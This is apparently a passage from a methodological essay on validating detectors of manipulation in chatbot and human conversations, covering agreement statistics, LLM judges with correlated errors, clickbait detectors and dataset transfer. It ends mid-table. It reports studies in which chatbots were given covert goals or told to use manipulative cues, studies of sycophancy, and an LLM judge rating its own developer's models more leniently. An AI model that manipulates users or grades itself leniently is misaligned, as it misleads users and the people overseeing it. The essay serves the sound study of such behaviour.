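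The challenge set also has a different mix of cues from the real conversations. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and the maligning of out-groups were the most frequent cues in the real conversations, but the challenge set includes up to 100 replies for each cue. A rare cue that the judge handles badly could therefore lower the average much more in the challenge set than in real use.

The clear set has the opposite problem because its examples were chosen for being clear. Its three figures together imply that about 39% of its items contained the cue in question. In the experiment where the model had only a covert goal, the judge found any of the eight cues in just 8.8% of replies.

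The judge's accuracy in practice depends on what share of replies are hard, which neither test set measures. If one reply in ten resembled the challenge set and the rest resembled the clear set, accuracy would be about 91%. If half resembled the challenge set, it would be about 76%. To measure that accuracy, the team would need people to label a random sample of replies, including ones that no version of the judge had flagged.

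Publishing the challenge results was useful because a reader who saw only the results for the clear set would think the judge had more or less solved the problem.

### Experts, laypeople and two very low alphas

Domain experts also labelled a small number of replies from the challenge set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the experts agreed more often with the judge than with laypeople, and suggest that the judge has captured a "more stable, albeit conservative, representation" of the cues.

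The ordering is right, but both values are very low. An alpha of 0.15 means raters disagree 85% as often as they would by chance, and −0.046 means they disagree slightly more often than they would by chance. The two LLM judges in the customer-service study by Jiang and colleagues reached 0.60 on the harder of their two questions.

Suppose the sample had 40 replies and every rater flagged half of them. An alpha of 0.15 would mean that the experts and the judge agreed on about 23 replies, and an alpha of −0.046 would mean that the experts and the laypeople agreed on about 19. Raters flagging half the replies at random would agree on about 20. The difference of four replies could easily be due to chance, and the published results include neither the sample size nor a margin of error.

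Agreement was low partly because the team built a challenge set with few obvious cases. In an ordinary sample, raters agree easily on such cases, which raises alpha. The definitions also rely on the rater's judgment. An appeal to fear has to stimulate "excessive" negative emotion, and scapegoating means laying blame "unfairly". Two careful people can apply the same definition to the same reply and disagree about what is excessive.

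Even if the gap is real, it may have little to do with how well the judge detects manipulation. The cue definitions came from workshops with professors who study influence. Experts from the same fields might agree slightly more with a model trained on much of their literature than with members of the public, even if neither the experts nor the model is better at spotting manipulation.

Calling the judge's representation stable would require evidence of reliability, such as matching labels on repeated runs. It would also help to know whether the experts agreed with one another on these replies, but Akbulut and colleagues don't report this. If the experts' alpha was near zero, there was no expert standard for the judge to approach. These two numbers support, at most, the conclusion that nobody has yet shown that the judge, the experts and the laypeople are detecting the same thing on hard cases.

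### Agreement on rare labels

Researchers often report raw agreement, the share of texts on which two raters give the same label. It is misleading for rare labels in the same way as accuracy. If two raters each flag 5% of messages at random, they both flag a message 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). They agree on 90.5% of messages, but their kappa is 0.

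The table compares them with two raters who are actually paying attention. Each pair labels 10,000 messages, and every rater flags 500.

| | Random raters | Attentive raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 25 | 300 |
| Only one flags | 950 | 400 |
| Neither flags | 9,025 | 9,300 |
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.58 |
| Share of one rater's flags that the other also made | 5% | 60% |

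Raw agreement is only 5.5 points higher for raters who share most of their flags than for raters who share none. The last row shows the difference much better because it excludes the thousands of messages that no rater flagged.

Real data also show that higher raw agreement can come with a lower kappa. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 768 chatbot replies to users who described their own scheming, self-centred or callous behaviour and asked for approval. GPT-4o judged whether each reply refused to engage, reinforced the behaviour, corrected it or was ambivalent. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same replies, the two models agreed on 88.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.574. In a separate test against human labels, GPT-4o's agreement was lower, at 82.7%, but its kappa was higher, at 0.768.

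The human test had a higher kappa despite lower raw agreement because the two samples had different mixes of categories. GPT-4o had called 694 of the 768 replies corrective, so the two models would agree about 73% of the time by chance. The human test used similar numbers of replies from each category, so chance agreement was about 25%.

Kappa only partly solves the problem, because it also depends on how common the label is. The attentive raters' 96% agreement gives a kappa of 0.58 when they flag 5% of messages, but it would give 0.92 if they flagged half. Ranking two detectors by kappas from test sets with very different flag rates therefore makes little sense. If a report gives the four counts (both flag, only the first rater, only the second, neither), readers can calculate whichever agreement statistic they need.

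### What the annotators see, and when the pass mark is set

The result of a human check also depends heavily on its design. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a study of AI agents trying to persuade other AI agents, a small model labelled each message for six classic principles of influence (reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity). All six can appear in honest persuasion, so the labels don't identify manipulation.

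Two annotators then checked 50 messages. For each principle, they saw a badge showing the classifier's answer (PRESENT or ABSENT), next to a definition and a worked example, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. They marked 87.3% of the 600 answers correct. The researchers describe this evaluation as blind, but the annotators were only kept from knowing which model had written each message and which classifier had labelled it. This prevented them from favouring a particular company's model, but the badge could still influence them.

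The classifier's suggestions probably influence annotators most on borderline messages. For a vaguely friendly message, an annotator might accept either PRESENT or ABSENT for liking. The 87.3% is the share of the classifier's answers that annotators found acceptable, which could be well above the share they would have given themselves. One could convert their marks into labels and calculate a kappa, but the suggestions would have influenced those labels too.

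Reversing some of the badges at random would be an easy way to measure their influence on the annotators. Annotators unaffected by the badges would accept about 13% of the reversed answers. If they accepted 40%, the original figure would be much weaker evidence of agreement. The design does catch blatant errors. The annotators accepted 86.2% of the PRESENT answers and 88.2% of the ABSENT ones, so the overall acceptance rate doesn't come mainly from principles that were obviously missing.

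Henestrosa and colleagues hid the judge's labels from three annotators, who independently coded 55 replies without discussing them. All three gave the same label to only 28 replies. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.526. The team used the majority label and dropped the three replies on which all the annotators differed. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the majority on 43 of the remaining 52.

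The judge's kappa against the majority was 0.768, higher than the kappa between any two annotators (0.463 to 0.623). A majority vote is more reliable than a single annotator's label, so this difference doesn't show that the judge outperforms people. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Dropping the three disputed replies also raised the judge's kappa.

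The team also sampled about 14 replies from each of the judge's categories, although the judge had labeled 532 replies in the full pool corrective and only 14 refusals. Hiding the labels did not correct this imbalance. The human majority agreed with the judge on all the sampled refusals, but on only 8 of the 12 replies it had labeled corrective. Weighting the results by how common each category was in the pool gives an accuracy of about 69%, well below the published 82.7%. This estimate is very rough because it depends heavily on those 12 replies.

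Six of the judge's nine errors were replies that people thought reinforced the user's bad behaviour but the judge labelled corrective or ambivalent. In the final study, which used newer chatbots, the judge labelled about 90% of replies corrective. If it made the same kind of mistake there, the chatbots were more indulgent than that figure suggests.

All three annotators also belonged to the research team, and one led the study. Henestrosa and colleagues acknowledge that outside annotators would have been better. People who wrote the categories together may share assumptions that outsiders wouldn't.

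Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, set the thresholds for validating their measures in advance to guard against a different bias. They ran six language models through staged tasks and scored them with rule-based programs. In the sales task, a scripted buyer asks the model five factual questions, and a program compares each answer with the product's true record and labels it accurate, misleading or false. The team required the program to agree with hand coding on at least 90% of answers before they would report the measure, and it agreed on all 30.

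Another program was meant to identify which candidate each remark in a committee discussion referred to. The team required 85% agreement with human coding, and dropped the program when it reached only 76.9%. This didn't affect their main measure for that task, which used the ratings that the models submitted. Without the 85% threshold, the team could easily have reported 76.9% as reasonable agreement and kept using the program.

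Passing a threshold is weaker evidence when the sample is small or the coders aren't independent. In the sales check, the authors coded the 30 answers themselves. A program that is right only about 90% of the time would still get 30 out of 30 in about one test in twenty, so a perfect score only just supports the 90% requirement. The choice of statistic also matters, because the two random raters who each flag 5% of messages would pass both the 85% and the 90% thresholds. This may not affect the sales check, where the labels may not be rare, but anyone who copies the method for a rare tactic should use a statistic on which random raters would not pass.

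A team could combine these safeguards by drawing a random sample, hiding the detector's labels from outside annotators and setting the pass mark beforehand. The main requirement would be the annotators' time.

### Agreement varies by tactic

Agreement can differ widely between tactics, even when the overall figure is high. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, annotators accepted 91% of the answers on social proof, 83% on reciprocity and 81% on liking. In a study of 24 outputs, kappa was 0.630 for tone policing (objecting to how people say something instead of answering it) and 0.111 for sycophancy. Changing one label in that study would move raw agreement by about four percentage points, so the kappa values are rough estimates.

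A plausible reason for the pattern is that some labels require more judgment than others. Readers can usually point to the words that claim everyone else has signed up, or that tell someone to calm down. To call a compliment sycophantic, they need to decide whether the person deserved it, and perhaps whether the model would have said the same to someone else. Liking also requires judgment, because chatbots are friendly nearly all the time and readers have to decide when friendliness becomes a technique.

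In Henestrosa and colleagues' study, the human majority confirmed every reply that the judge labeled a refusal, but only 8 of the 13 it labeled ambivalent. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, whereas an ambivalent reply has to contain both sympathy and criticism, and the reader must weigh how much there is of each.

The 0.948 that Akbulut and colleagues report for their clear set covers all eight cues, so accuracy on any one cue could be much lower. If the judge were 97% accurate on seven equally common cues and 79% accurate on the eighth, the average would be about 0.948. Someone who wanted to know whether a chatbot makes people doubt their own perception could be relying on the judge's least accurate cue without knowing it. Uneven accuracy can also distort comparisons between models. If one chatbot mostly flatters and another mostly invents deadlines, a judge that is poor at spotting flattery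 will make the first look less manipulative by comparison.

### "It matches humans, so it measures manipulation"

This argument is rarely written out in full. It needs at least five premises:

1. The detector's labels match people's labels more often than chance, without the detector having influenced those people.
2. It would match them about as well on the texts it will meet in use.
3. The people's labels are correct.
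4. The detector and the people agree because they respond to the same thing in the text.
5. That thing is manipulation.

For the DeepMind judge, the first premise is well supported on clear cases. It is doubtful on the challenge set, because a program that flagged everything might have done better. The second premise is untested because there is no random sample.

Reference labels cause the most trouble in the third case. If annotators mislabel 10% of messages, a detector that gets every message right will score only 90% against their labels, while one that copies all their mistakes will score 100%. Ranking by agreement would put the worse detector first. The problem grows as detectors improve, because a larger share of the remaining disagreements will be the annotators' errors. Adding annotators helps if their mistakes are independent. But if they all believe, for example, that manipulators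 sound angry, a vote among 50 of them will repeat the mistake and make it look more certain.

For a few tactics, researchers don't need to rely on readers' judgment. Zaman and colleagues wrote the product records, so they knew whether a seller who claimed there were no defects was telling the truth. Appeals to guilt can't be checked this way, because no record shows how guilty a person ought to feel.

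The fourth premise is false when the detector and the annotators use the same shortcut, as the model and the human raters did with the speed-dating transcripts. More human labels can't rule this out, but tests with rewritten messages can help.

The fifth premise is often false by design. The annotators who checked for social proof and liking were never asked about manipulation, and even the DeepMind annotators judged only whether a reply contained a particular cue. Even if all the earlier premises held, they would therefore show only that the classifier finds those cues as well as people do. That is enough for some purposes, including tracking whether a new model frightens people more than the last one did.

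Agreement with human judges still matters, but it is better for catching bad classifiers than for proving that one is good. A classifier that clearly disagrees with careful readers about obvious cases is probably faulty, and it would take strong evidence of another kind to show otherwise.

### Disagreement as information

Some disagreement between annotators is noise, because people get tired or misread an instruction. Annotators may also disagree because they mean different things by "manipulation", as philosophers do. Researchers usually treat all disagreement as noise and remove it with a majority vote.

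If the same annotators label the same messages again a few weeks later and contradict their earlier labels, they are inconsistent. If they repeat their labels but still disagree with one another, they are probably applying different standards. High agreement among experts and among laypeople, but little between the two groups, would suggest that each group has its own stable idea of manipulation. If agreement is also low within each group, the definitions or the examples are probably at fault. The agreement of −0.046 between experts and laypeople in the DeepMind study fits both patterns, since there are no figures for agreement within each group.

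If experts and laypeople do have different ideas of manipulation, it isn't obvious that the experts' idea should be preferred. Experts know the research and can recognise a technique from its description, but laypeople can better report how people ordinarily use the word, which matters for an app that warns the public about manipulation. No single detector can satisfy two groups that use the word differently, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of "aggressiveness".

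The person targeted may, like Dana, know things that neither group does, but she may also fail to notice the manipulation. In the DeepMind experiments on public policy, participants rated the chatbot on a five-point scale after talking to it. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative cues, the judge flagged replies more than three times as often as when the model had only a covert goal. Participants' average helpfulness rating barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.24. Their agreement that the chatbot gave a balanced perspective fell from 3.70 to 3.50, and their agreement that its main priority was to help them decide well fell from 3.64 to 3.50.

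Nobody asked the participants whether the chatbot had manipulated them, so these ratings are only indirect evidence. The participants may have noticed a slight difference, or the judge may have flagged many things that the participants reasonably considered harmless. The ratings can count for or against the judge, depending on the theory of manipulation. On the hidden-influence account, we would expect the target of successful manipulation to notice little. On the pressure account, a target who notices little gives us reason to doubt that there was much pressure.

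Akbulut and colleagues plan to refine their definitions and develop training for human raters. This would very likely raise agreement, and some of the increase would be real progress, because untrained raters overlook things. But training also teaches raters to apply the researchers' definition in place of their own. If raters at first consider cherry-picked facts manipulative, then learn to ignore them because they aren't on the researchers' list, agreement will improve but the measure will become narrower. Keeping the untrained raters' labels, and recording which group each label came from, would let other researchers check whether this had happened.

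## Agreement between different detectors

A detector that matches its annotators may have learned their mistakes along with their good judgement. One check is to compare it with a second detector, built from different texts and different people's labels. Agreement between the two is called convergent evidence. If both flag the brother's message to Dana, and keep agreeing over thousands of other messages, the habits of one group of annotators are less likely to explain the results.

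Agreement between two detectors is evidence that they measure manipulation only if they could have gone wrong in different ways. The detector trained on scam reports learned to flag any mention of money. Another detector trained on the same reports will flag the brother's message for the same bad reason, so its agreement adds almost no evidence. If a detector trained on arguments between couples, where money rarely came up, also flagged the message, it would have to be reacting to something else, perhaps the guilt trip, and its agreement would be much stronger evidence.

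### How many opinions a panel of judges contains

LLM judges make convenient second detectors because a researcher can keep the prompt and swap the model. But different models are trained on much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine LLM judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

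A standard formula converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, so nine matching votes provide about as much evidence as two votes from judges with unrelated errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Pairs of judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. A different model is therefore a better check than a near-copy, but its errors are still far from independent. Neither study was about manipulation, where the overlap could well be greater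 if the models have all learned the same popular assumptions about how manipulators talk.

Two measures can agree because the same model produced both. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user and scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. It reports a correlation of −0.89 between the total score and an index of how well the user resisted. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations. If it also scored the resistance, as seems likely, both numbers could reflect one model's criteria for manipulation rather than two separate measures.

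### How much agreement to expect by chance

Chance agreement is also a problem with more than two detectors. If four independent detectors each flag 20% of texts, they are unanimous on about 41% of texts, almost always because all four pass the text (0.8⁴ ≈ 41%) and rarely because all four flag it (0.2⁴ = 0.16%). Unanimity falls to 12.5% if each flags 50% and rises to about 81% if each flags 5%. A report that four detectors agreed on half the texts means little without their flag rates and a statement of whether "agreed" means all four or an average over pairs.

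In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models used identical prompts to label the same answers for three categories of treatment advice. Raw agreement was high for one category because all three models answered "False" nearly every time. The average kappa was only 0.118, so using the same prompt doesn't guarantee agreement.

Kappa can also be uninformative when a label is very common or very rare. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in voice conversations, reports kappas that were zero or undefined despite high agreement, because some techniques appeared in nearly every conversation. The researchers also used PABAK, an adjusted statistic that assumes chance agreement is always 50%. For sycophancy, the LLM judge and a researcher agreed 94.7% of the time, which gave a PABAK of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.64. PABAK doesn't solve the problem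 for rare labels, though, because the two random raters who each flag 5% of messages would still score 0.81.

### Three studies of clickbait

The clearest direct comparison is between detectors of clickbait, headlines that hint at something without revealing it so that readers click out of curiosity. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with readers and then compares four detectors.

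The first experiment used real clickbait headlines that three detectors, with reported accuracies of 90% to 93%, had all flagged. Some were edited so that each had only one of seven typical features, such as a list, a question or a superlative. Each of 149 participants saw eight headlines, one for each feature and one that wasn't clickbait, and could press "read more" or "share".

The ordinary headlines aroused the most curiosity, averaging 4.48 on a seven-point scale, while the seven kinds of clickbait averaged between 3.51 and 4.12. The difference was statistically significant for five of the seven. Participants pressed "read more" 84 times for ordinary headlines and between 55 and 77 times for each kind of clickbait. But the headlines were about different topics, and some of those classed as ordinary were fairly dramatic, such as one with an exclamation mark that announced a secret deal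 on Iran's nuclear programme.

The second experiment kept the topic constant. A former journalist wrote eight headlines for one story about Iran, and each of 249 participants saw one headline. Curiosity, clicks and shares did not differ significantly between the headlines. With only one story and about 31 people per headline, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

In the first experiment, readers found headlines that three detectors had all flagged as clickbait no more intriguing than ordinary ones. This is a problem for anyone who relies on agreement between detectors. If clickbait is supposed to work by arousing curiosity, their agreement must reflect something else, perhaps a style of writing.

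In the third study, the researchers added a fourth detector, with a reported accuracy of 96%, and ran all four on 371 headlines. Two detectors were trained on headlines labelled by people. The other two were trained on headlines labelled by source, so a BuzzFeed headline counted as clickbait and a *Wall Street Journal* headline didn't. Each pair had one deep-learning model and one that used an older method (naive Bayes or a support vector machine).

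All four detectors gave the same label to 175 of the 371 headlines (47%), flagging 139 and passing 36. How much of this agreement could be chance depends on each detector's flag rate, which can be worked out from the pairwise results. For any two detectors, the flag rates add up to 1, plus the share of headlines that both flagged, minus the share that neither flagged. Solving for all four gives rates of about 72%, 74%, 60% and 60%. Independent detectors with these rates would agree unanimously on about 20% of headlines, or 75. The real detectors did so more than twice as often, so their labels were clearly related.

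The four detectors still agreed far less than you would expect from their reported accuracies. Their reported error rates were 7%, 7%, 10% and 4%, which add up to 28%. If those rates had held for these headlines, all four would have been right, and so agreed, on at least 72% of them, even if their errors were related. So either some of the detectors were much less accurate on these headlines than on their own test sets, or they were accurate about different things.

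The headlines may have been unusually hard to classify. Molina and colleagues note that even headlines that all four detectors classified as not clickbait could contain clickbait features, such as superlatives. They suggest that the detectors disagreed because of differences in labelling and model type, and note that the two trained on human labels agreed most. The table shows all six pairs, with kappas calculated from the published percentages.

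| Pair | In common | Agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep learning, human labels / Support vector machine, human labels | Human labels | 78% | 0.52 |
| Deep learning, source labels / Support vector machine, human labels | Neither | 75% | 0.47 |
| Deep learning, human labels / Naive Bayes, source labels | Neither | 74% | 0.33 |
| Deep learning, human labels / Deep learning, source labels | Deep learning | 70% | 0.34 |
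| Naive Bayes, source labels / Deep learning, source labels | Source labels | 64% | 0.21 |
| Naive Bayes, source labels / Support vector machine, human labels | Older methods | 64% | 0.21 |

The two detectors trained on source labels agreed about as little as any pair, and pairs with nothing in common agreed more on average than pairs that shared a labelling method. Six pairs are too few to establish much, but they don't support the idea that differences in labelling alone explain the disagreement.

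The choice of detector also affected the findings about readers. With three of the detectors, headlines with lists, "wh" words (such as "why" and "what") or demonstrative adjectives (such as "this") received more engagement on social media than non-clickbait. With the support vector machine, none of these differences was significant.

The arithmetic also applies to manipulation in dialogue, as does the finding that detectors with high individual accuracy can disagree a lot, but the 47% figure does not. Agreement could be lower because a headline is a single line, while manipulation may depend on something said three pages earlier or on facts outside the text. It could also be higher, without being more meaningful, because modern LLM judges probably share more training data than these four detectors did.

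### Judges from different developers

No published study of manipulation in dialogue seems to have used several separately built detectors to label the same conversations, as the third clickbait study did. Some studies do compare LLM judges. For DarkBench, Kran and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each judge the same 9,240 conversations. Kappas were low in some categories, but the judges broadly agreed about how each developer's models compared with those of other developers.

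These results are compatible. Two judges who each flag 30 of 100 conversations from one chatbot and 10 of 100 from another rank the chatbots identically, even if they never flag the same conversation. Agreement on rankings gives some support to a comparison between chatbots, but none to a warning about a particular message.

Judges can also agree on a ranking while one of them favours its own developer's models. The Gemini judge rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. Yue and colleagues' ranking could have a similar problem, because it comes from a single OpenAI judge. They found that four of the five most capable models for which they had general scores also scored highest for manipulation. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They suggest that better alignment or safety constraints may explain this, and they may be right, but a judge from another developer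 would help to rule out leniency.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on individual cases. In its simulation of New York City, some AI agents try to reach a destination while others try to talk them into passing billboards. Judges from three developers rated 200 journeys on a scale of 1 to 5. They agreed fairly well on how directly the agent pursued its goal (alpha of 0.65), but poorly on how susceptible it was to manipulation (alpha of 0.20, with pairwise kappas from 0.13 to 0.30).

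This is weaker evidence about manipulation detectors than it appears, because the judges rated the target rather than the message. It may be hard to tell a harmless detour from a successful manipulation by looking at the agent's route and reasoning, which is what the judges saw. The scale may also have confused them. It is called "manipulation susceptibility", but its published definition is the extent to which an agent *resists* distraction. If the judges' prompt used the same wording, a 5 could mean either very gullible or very resistant.

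LLM judges have agreed more often on other questions, including how chatbots responded to users who described bad behaviour and whether customer-service replies exploited the customer's situation. Agreement therefore varies a lot with the question, and even where it is higher, judges could still disagree about many conversations.

### Moving a detector to another dataset

Another kind of convergent evidence comes from running one detector on datasets that different teams collected and labelled. Three datasets of human conversation are useful here. MentalManip uses film scripts, ReaMent uses web videos, and LegalCon, which *CLAIM* introduced, uses both court transcripts and staged courtroom television shows.

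A detector can do worse on a new dataset because people talk differently there, which is clearly a fault in the detector. It can also do worse because the new annotators count different things as manipulation, in which case the detector isn't clearly at fault.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation*, tested four large models on all three datasets without training them for the task. The table shows the share of dialogues each model flagged, calculated from the published precision, recall and test-set counts.

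| | MentalManip (films) | ReaMent (web videos) | LegalCon (courtrooms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 91% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 91% | 92% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 67% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% | 91% | 14% |
| Human annotators | 69% | 70% | 61% |

Gao and colleagues built ReaMent from web videos, whereas MentalManip uses films. They kept the MentalManip definition of manipulation and accepted only annotators who scored at least 85% on a test of MentalManip dialogues. From MentalManip to ReaMent, recall fell by 4.5 points for DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 for GPT-5 Chat and 21 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It rose by 7 points for Llama 3, but Llama 3 had an advantage because the researchers had used it, together with key phrases from MentalManip, to find candidate dialogues for ReaMent. This procedure also makes the two datasets more alike than films and everyday life are.

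Recall fell from between 87% and 99% on film dialogues to between 21% and 46% on courtroom dialogues. Precision was at least 90%, so the annotators agreed with nearly all of the models' flags, but they labelled two to four times as many dialogues manipulative as the models flagged. Perhaps the models handle the domain poorly and fail to flag a lawyer's insinuating questions because such questions are normal in a courtroom. Or perhaps LegalCon's annotators had a broader definition of manipulation. These results can't distinguish the two explanations. Asking LegalCon's annotators to label some of the film dialogues would help, because it would change the definition while keeping the domain fixed.

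LegalCon's labels are at least fairly consistent. When Gao and colleagues trained small models on LegalCon, the best reached 91% accuracy, compared with 65% for the best large model without that training. The labels therefore follow a pattern that models can learn, though it could be specific to courtrooms or to LegalCon's annotators.

Results can change almost as much when the dataset stays the same. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (Ma, Na and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on MentalManip. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 missed 187 manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 96 others. When it first summarised each speaker's intentions, it missed 130 and wrongly flagged 110. In later tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5 Chat erred mostly in the other direction, with about 16 misses and 144 false alarms. The two teams used different samples and prompts,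 but both sampled from the dialogues on which MentalManip's annotators had agreed.

*ConVAWG* (2026) tests transfer more directly, by training a detector only on MentalManip and then running it on synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls. The detector's AUC rose from 0.807 on MentalManip to 0.904 on the synthetic dialogues. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random manipulative dialogue above a random non-manipulative one.

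The synthetic dialogues may have been easier. The detector flagged 99% to 100% of them at the two highest levels of escalation, but also 37% at the lowest. It put the dialogues in roughly the right order, but using it for warnings would probably require a different cut-off. Training on the synthetic dialogues before MentalManip didn't improve the AUC on MentalManip, which was 0.806.

Some tests change both the domain and the definition. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) took a model trained to recognise six strategies of information manipulation in conversations and tested it on 121 courtroom videos labelled truthful or deceptive. The model had no training on the courtroom videos, but its macro-F1 (which balances precision and recall for both labels) was 59.3, compared with 44.8 for the original model. Accuracy rose from 53% to 62%, a difference of 11 videos. This suggests some overlap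 between information manipulation and deception, but so small a difference is weak evidence.

MultiManip, a dataset from reality shows, would allow a cleaner test. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) aligns the dataset's list of manipulation techniques with MentalManip's, so a detector trained on films could be tested in a new domain with a similar definition of manipulation. But the conversations involve more than two people, so the larger groups could also cause a drop in performance.

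### Two readings of disagreement

When two detectors disagree, at least one may be invalid, or each may validly measure a different part of a broad construct. For example, one may detect guilt trips and the other false urgency.

How two detectors were built can help explain why they disagree. A detector built on Akbulut and colleagues' cues should disagree with one built on the DarkBench categories, because the two lists have little in common. But if two LLM judges receive the same definition and still disagree, it is harder to argue that they were designed to measure different parts of manipulation. Either one judge is applying the definition badly, or the definition is so vague that each judge is using its own.

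A controlled test could distinguish the two readings. Writers would produce conversations on several topics, each in a clean version and in versions that add only a guilt trip, only false urgency or only a misleading omission. Suppose one detector flags 80% of the guilt trips, 15% of the misleading omissions and 10% of the clean versions, while another flags 15%, 75% and 10% of the same groups. They would disagree on most of the manipulative conversations, yet each would be a reasonable measure of one tactic. If this pattern also held for new writers and topics, it would support the view that manipulation is a broad construct with separate parts.

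If a detector flagged the manipulative versions no more often than the clean ones, but flagged most conversations about money, it would be invalid for all three tactics. The test could also show that both detectors respond to the same tactics but use different cut-offs, in which case adjusting one cut-off would remove much of the disagreement. This possibility is worth checking first because it is easy to test and because the flag rates in the courtroom results were so far from the annotators'.

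The existing studies don't settle the question. The four clickbait detectors agreed well beyond chance, with an overall kappa of about 0.34, but that fits both readings. The comparisons of manipulation judges mostly report how often the judges agree, not which tactics they disagree about. Until someone runs a test like this, the score from a detector that has only been shown to find guilt trips should be labeled a guilt-trip score, even if another detector agrees with it.

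## Telling manipulation apart from persuasion, hostility and emotion

Two detectors can give similar scores because both are sensitive to angry language. To rule this out, researchers need discriminant evidence that the score stays roughly the same when something other than manipulation changes. None of the messages in this table is manipulative, and the two in each row differ mainly in one property.

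| Property | First message | Second message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostility | "No, I can't lend you £200." | "No, I can't lend you £200, you idiot." |
| Emotion | "Mum's scan is on Friday." | "Mum's scan is on Friday and I'm terrified." |
| Topic | "Can you lend me your ladder?" | "Can you lend me £50?" |
| Dialect | "Could you lend me ten pounds? I have no money until Friday." | "Lend us a tenner? I'm skint till Friday." |
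| Persuasive intent | "The train takes two hours and the coach takes four." | "Take the train. It takes two hours and the coach takes four." |

If a detector scores the second messages much higher, it has probably learned a confound, a property that often accompanied manipulation in its training data. A dialect confound would be especially unfair, because it would raise the scores of everyone who speaks that dialect, whatever they said. Neither MentalManip nor ChatbotManip, the two datasets this section examines most closely, includes results by dialect, so it isn't known whether detectors trained on them have learned such a confound.

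### How MentalManip's dialogues reached the annotators

*MentalManip* was one of the first datasets of manipulative conversation, and many later detectors depend on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) started with 220,579 exchanges from film scripts. Most film dialogue isn't manipulative, so they searched for exchanges that were likely to be manipulative before asking people to label any.

First, they searched Google for "phrases manipulative people use" and reduced the results to 175 key phrases, including "you are too sensitive", "watch your step" and "I do not remember". They kept any dialogue with a sentence that contained most or all of the words in a phrase, which gave them 1,406 dialogues. The phrases are what writers of advice websites think manipulators say, so this step favours the popular stereotype, and some of the phrases are plain threats. Annotators could still label a matched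 dialogue as manipulative or not. The larger problem is that manipulation that used different wording could enter the dataset only by the second route.

On that route, GPT-4 Turbo flagged dialogues from the whole collection. Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 of the flagged dialogues and found only 464 manipulative. They trained BERT, a small language model, on these 1,378 examples to separate manipulation from general toxicity, then ran it on everything GPT-4 had flagged, which produced 3,739 candidates. BERT could reject GPT-4's false alarms but could not recover manipulative dialogues that GPT-4 had missed, so the dataset leaves out any that also lacked a key phrase. If the filter worked as intended, it also discarded many dialogues that were toxic but not manipulative, and those would have been the best test of whether a detector confuses the two.

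The team also rewrote profanity in milder language to spare the annotators, which makes the dataset less useful for measuring how strongly detectors react to swearing.

Three students then labelled each dialogue as manipulative or not. They could tag each manipulative dialogue with up to three of 11 techniques and, if there was a victim, up to two of five vulnerabilities (naivety, dependency, over-responsibility, over-intellectualisation and low self-esteem). Four of the techniques are openly hostile: intimidation, shaming or belittlement, brandishing anger, and accusation. Another, "persuasion or seduction", includes using logical reasoning to make people lower their defences. The labels therefore cover some hostility and ordinary argument.

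Some annotators recognised the films, so their labels may reflect plot details that aren't in the text. Annotators also reported that long sessions made them oversensitive to signs of manipulation, which could have led them to label too many dialogues manipulative.

Some evidence suggests that the manipulation label doesn't simply track emotion or topic, though. When the team ran an emotion classifier on the dialogues, joy and anger were the two most common emotions in both the manipulative and non-manipulative groups. The two groups also overlapped heavily on a map of the dialogues' meanings, so topic alone probably doesn't reveal the label. But the emotion classifier assigned only one dominant emotion to each dialogue, so it couldn't distinguish anger at the listener from anger at someone else.

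*SELF-PERCEPT* objects that films follow tropes and may not resemble everyday conversation. It uses reality shows instead, though producers presumably edit those for drama too.

### False alarms on MentalManip

Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to classify a dialogue as manipulative if it contained general toxicity such as profanity. They tested three models on the 899 dialogues that all three annotators had labelled non-manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them as manipulative, Llama-2-13B flagged 879, and Llama-2-7B flagged 895.

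Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. The table shows how often detectors flagged each kind of dialogue in the test sets. The first three rows come from Gao and colleagues and the rest from Wang and colleagues, and the two teams used different test samples. Most of the percentages are calculated from published precision and recall.

| Detector | Manipulative dialogues flagged | Non-manipulative dialogues flagged |
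| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Chat | 96% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 82% |
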